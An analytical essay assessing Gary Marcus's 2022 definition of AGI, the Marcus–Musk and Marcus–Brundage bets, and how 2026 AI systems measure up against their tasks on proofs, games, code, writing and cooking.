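In August 2026, the definition's official page still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so we can infer little from them about current systems.

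Avoiding hallucination is part of memory retrieval and carries 4 points. One sample question asks for the strategy that won Napoleon his South African campaign, and a good answer points out that he never fought there. Both models scored zero on this part. A system that kept inventing facts but was otherwise perfect would score 96, which looks like near-success, but it would not qualify as AGI under Marcus's 2022 definition. The two definitions agree at the threshold of 100, which allows no failure in any area. Below that, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 with no long-term memory storage at all, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

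The new definition is more lenient than the 2022 wording because it drops physical skills, such as working in a kitchen. But it is also stricter, because it describes a score of 100 as the mark of a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, from calculus to telling which of two notes is higher. Most people would presumably fall short, so Legg's complaint applies more strongly to this definition than to the 2022 one.

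### The 2026 exchange in *Nature*

In February 2026 four researchers argued in *Nature* that AGI had arrived (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). According to Daily Nous, they start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can ...". They argue that we judge one another's intelligence from behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head, and should judge machines the same way.

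Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes Chen and colleagues' evidence as a series of tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time in a Turing test, where they try to tell a machine from a person by text alone. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. Chen and colleagues hold that the best language models have reached both tiers but not the third, revolutionary discovery, which few people reach either.

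Their answer on reliability is that people also have false memories and biases, so hallucination should not disqualify a machine. That rebuts any demand for perfection, including the calculator argument. Whether a model meets the 2022 definition still depends on how often it errs compared with people. A commenter at Daily Nous adds that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their knowledge ends, and bets that the professor's errors would fall where predicted, whereas a language model's errors are unpredictable. Researchers could test that claim by asking professors and models to predict their own mistakes.

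Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied with a short letter in *Nature* and a longer essay, accusing Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI and of relying on benchmarks, which companies can game by training on similar material. They say the Turing test is weak evidence because the chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed it by exploiting gullible judges. This is a good objection to the lowest tier of the evidence, but it doesn't apply to the expert tier. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, which is a forecast about adoption as much as ability. Their complaint that models struggle with long tasks has quickly become dated, since METR now puts the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours.

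The charge of redefinition is weak. Chen and colleagues' starting point differs from the "classic" definition Marcus gave in 2025 mainly by the word "almost". The essay also treats economic definitions as a recent departure, yet Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition already required systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI wrote its charter four years before ChatGPT came out, so it did not write the charter to fit a chatbot. A better example of a moved goalpost is the $100 billion in profit that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered as a criterion. Hendrycks and colleagues reject it because narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

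The essay also argues that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence. Its main evidence is a comparison of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same classification, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. This is a failing that Marcus's 2022 definition covers. But the researchers found it by observing behaviour, since confidence is part of the answer. The finding supports Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 recommendation to improve an inadequate test rather than add a rule about how a system must be built.

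The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues at Daily Nous that a large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could in principle handle any task done through a keyboard, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table would appear to learn, improvise and avoid mistakes, so judged by behaviour it would meet all four of Marcus's conditions. Marcus would need a fifth condition about mechanism to exclude it.

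Marcus could reply that the condition was there all along, because his definition covers "any intelligence" with the four qualities and a table is not an intelligence. That would make his 2022 and 2026 positions consistent, but the definition would then presuppose an account of what counts as intelligence, and two people who disagreed about that could not use it to settle a bet. The tweet's "there might be many" also counts against so narrow a reading. If the essay means that statistical approximation can never count, however well it performs, then Marcus did raise his standard in 2026.

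## What tests did Marcus attach, and has AI passed them?

Marcus attached tests to his definition so that two people could settle a bet without first agreeing on what intelligence is. He adapted the five tasks in his 2022 letter from a piece he had just written with Ernest Davis, at the request of someone working with the forecasting site Metaculus. Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to:

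- watch a film and give an accurate account of the characters, their conflicts and their motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert, without just gluing existing libraries together
- convert arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check

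### The offer to Musk

Musk would win if AI passed at least three of the five tests. Marcus argued that if it passed only one or two, nobody could say it had achieved the "general" part of AGI.

The writer Vivek Wadhwa matched Marcus's $100,000, and within days other supporters raised the pool to $500,000. Wadhwa and Marcus report that Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet on his website, and that an AI conference offered to host a debate. Musk did not respond, so nobody took the other side of the bet and no judges were appointed for the five tasks.

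In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system must do the three tasks, because three separate systems "would obviously not count as general". This made the bet's conditions stricter, since the original wording would have allowed separate programs for novels, code and proofs. But the change only made the bet match the definition, which describes one intelligence.

Musk also predicted that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus recounts that he offered to bet against that too, and that an investor, Damion Hankejh, proposed raising the stake to $10 million. Taylor later judged Musk's prediction mostly false in *2025 in AI predictions*, though she noted that AI's uneven abilities make the prediction hard to evaluate.

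### The bet with Brundage

In December 2024 Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier after advising it on readiness for AGI, agreed to a bet with Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. They left out physical tasks such as cooking because advances in hardware are unpredictable and Brundage had followed robotics less closely.

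They describe four tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as requiring experts and four as testing the limits of the most proficient people. The order of their list suggests this grouping:

| Human level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; answer questions about a new novel; write brief biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
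| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases; write 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert published proofs into checkable form |

If AI can do eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Someone who cared only about the money would need to be about 91% sure of winning to take Brundage's side. But both men have pledged to donate their amounts even if they win, so the result only affects who chooses the charity.

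A panel that both men accept will decide, with broad discretion. Under one rule, which favours Brundage, the judges should count a task as done if AI could feasibly do it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried. The rules also allow some tailoring of the AI to each task, but not ten completely separate systems.

The two men have since amended two of the tasks to require biographies and obituaries that match the length and quality of those in the *New York Times*. They call this a clarification, but it makes the tasks harder, because few ordinary adults write that well.

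The amendment mostly makes the proof task easier. The mathematician Daniel Litt had raised concerns about the task's structure and discussed them with Davis, who first framed it. The test now covers only proofs that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics, or that need limited extra reading to connect to them. A system would pass by converting 20 out of 20 papers from different fields. That is still demanding, since a system that converts 95% of such papers would get all 20 right only about 36% of the time. But someone could run this test, unlike one that covered every proof in the literature.

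### Do the tests fit the definition?

Morris and colleagues agree that failing some of the five original tasks would show that a system is not an AGI, but they doubt that passing them would show that it is. Their doubt is justified, because a system could have won the bet for Musk by passing only the film, novel and proof tasks, even if it wrote unreliable code and could not cook. Those three tasks also don't test whether a system can learn a new skill.

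The bet with Brundage fills that gap with the video-game task but drops the kitchen task, which was the best test of resourcefulness. It also requires far more than the definition. Brundage needs a system that can do eight of the ten tasks, and only seven can be done without prize-winning ability, so the system must produce at least one book, screenplay or discovery of Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel calibre. Brundage would lose even if a machine satisfied Marcus's definition by matching a good professional in all four qualities.

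This doesn't make the bet inconsistent, because Marcus and Brundage say only that success at eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality. But it does mean a score of six or seven would be weak evidence against AGI. Failure at the tasks ordinary adults can do would be much stronger evidence against it.

The coding task also demands more than human-level ability if judges take "bug-free" literally. If professional programmers leave an average of one undetected bug in every 2,000 lines, a 10,000-line program would have about five, and fewer than 1% of such programs would have none.

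An unreliable model could pass most of the tasks, because only the proof test specifies a number of attempts. Suppose a model invents a case in one of every 50 legal briefs. It would have a 90% chance of passing a test of five briefs, but a law firm that used it for 500 briefs a year would file about ten with invented cases.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, Greg Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that AGI had become a marketing term.

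Within days, Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, with 400,000 more to come, so Huang had a commercial interest in the model's reputation. It was his second such declaration that year, as TechSpot noted in *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

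In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published the day the model was released, Marcus (2026) called it impressive and said that "THE key question" was how robust its abilities were. He expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He was relying on what he had heard, since he had not had early access to Astra, and he labelled the whole post very tentative.

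A week later the AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed since Alan Turing's Imitation Game. It included the ten tasks because Marcus had cited them in his reply to Huang. The society found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence. It relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for the Imitation Game.

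Taylor records that in 2025 Brundage predicted "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects by end of 2027". Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, and said he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. Taylor judged his forecast correct, though she thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task.

### Proofs and discoveries

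The proof task is the one AI has come closest to passing, though the judges' verdict is not due until after 2027. The AGI Society reports that in September OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that an internal model generated the proof and that the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the proof at 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

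So AI can produce checkable proofs at a very large scale. Neither result quite matches the task in the bet, because both started from new mathematics rather than published papers chosen by someone else. Two results also don't show how often a system would fail. The 20-paper test would give better evidence of the failure rate, and current systems have a good chance of passing it.

The discovery task is harder to judge because it allows "little or no human involvement". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the models for months, which is a good reason not to count the proof. The proposed Navier–Stokes solution is a better candidate, since OpenAI credits the proof to its model. The judges would have to decide how much people contributed, and whether mathematics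 can be "Nobel-calibre" science when it has no Nobel Prize.

Other results from November raise the same question about human involvement. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists a candidate theory of quantum gravity and solutions to a series of conjectures, some produced by a 16-year-old with her own AI pipeline. It adds that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

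Marcus also argued that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed Alpöge. This doesn't follow from his 2022 definition. Almost any human would need an expert's guidance to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, and most couldn't help much even then.

### Games and code

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, is the closest published test to the video-game task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, with the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves. With an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests, Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

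The bet's rules permit some tailoring, so they would probably allow the adapter. If they do, Astra's results count as consistently learning new games within this benchmark. But the benchmark's environments are small puzzles, and the task covers "almost any new video game", so the judges would also need to try full commercial games.

Jarred Sumner describes the most striking feat relevant to the coding task in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). He reports that, as the only engineer supervising Claude, he converted about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days. That is more than 50 times the length the task requires. But the old program already specified what the new one should do, whereas the task starts from a description or a conversation with someone who can't program. Finishing the conversion also doesn't show that the new code has no bugs. METR's time horizons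 don't show reliability either, because they are based on a 50% success rate.

### Films, books and legal briefs

Taylor's "perhaps" about the reading task refers to the models of 2025. A convincing test today would use films or novels released after the model was trained and prevent it from looking up reviews. The test would need many works, because the task forbids making anything up, and a model that described one plot perfectly could still invent a scene in the next.

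Made-up facts are also the main risk in obituaries and legal briefs. Artificial Analysis's hallucination rates are a poor guide to this risk, because a biographer or lawyer can look facts up. The relevant test would be to give the model a library or a legal database and check every citation.

No such check exists for the Pulitzer and Oscar tasks. The bet requires work of that calibre, not an actual prize, so the result will depend on the judges' taste.

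### The kitchen

The kitchen task appears only in the offer to Musk, but Metaculus wrote detailed criteria for it, which Manifold reproduces in *[Metaculus] Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*. A robot must cook at least twenty non-trivial dishes across at least three unfamiliar kitchens. It may take up to a week to learn where things are, but must then take no more than 130% of the time a professional would need and fail at no more than 1% of dishes.

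Twenty dishes are far too few to show that a robot meets the 1% limit on failures. A robot that ruined one dish in ten would still have a 12% chance of cooking all twenty successfully. The limit is also strict for a "competent cook", since plenty of good cooks spoil more than one dish in a hundred. Marcus predicted in 2025 that humanoid home robots would be "all demo and very little product" in 2026. A demonstration in one prepared kitchen would not meet these criteria.

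### Forecasts

In late 2024, forecasters gave AI a 96% chance of doing more than two of the five tasks before 2030, according to Metaculus' *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions*. They gave the film and novel tasks 99% each and the proof task 90%. A 2025 forecast in Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* gave the kitchen task only 26%. In January 2025, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning his bet against Brundage, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. These forecasts are consistent because the film, novel and proof tasks are enough to make three out of five, while Brundage needs AI to produce prize-calibre work two years sooner.

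They are also nearly two years old. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the 18 months of progress that followed and found that even people with excellent forecasting records had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. This suggests Brundage's chances are now better than the 17% he had in January 2025, but it doesn't show how much better.

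In mid-2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the first "weakly general" AI in September 2027 and the first general AI in November 2030. Metaculus's questions have their own criteria, so these dates can't be converted into odds on the bet.

Brundage can miss only two tasks. Even if the judges accept both the proofs and a discovery, he needs six of the other eight. If they then reject the books and the screenplays, he needs all six remaining tasks, including 10,000 lines of code without a bug.
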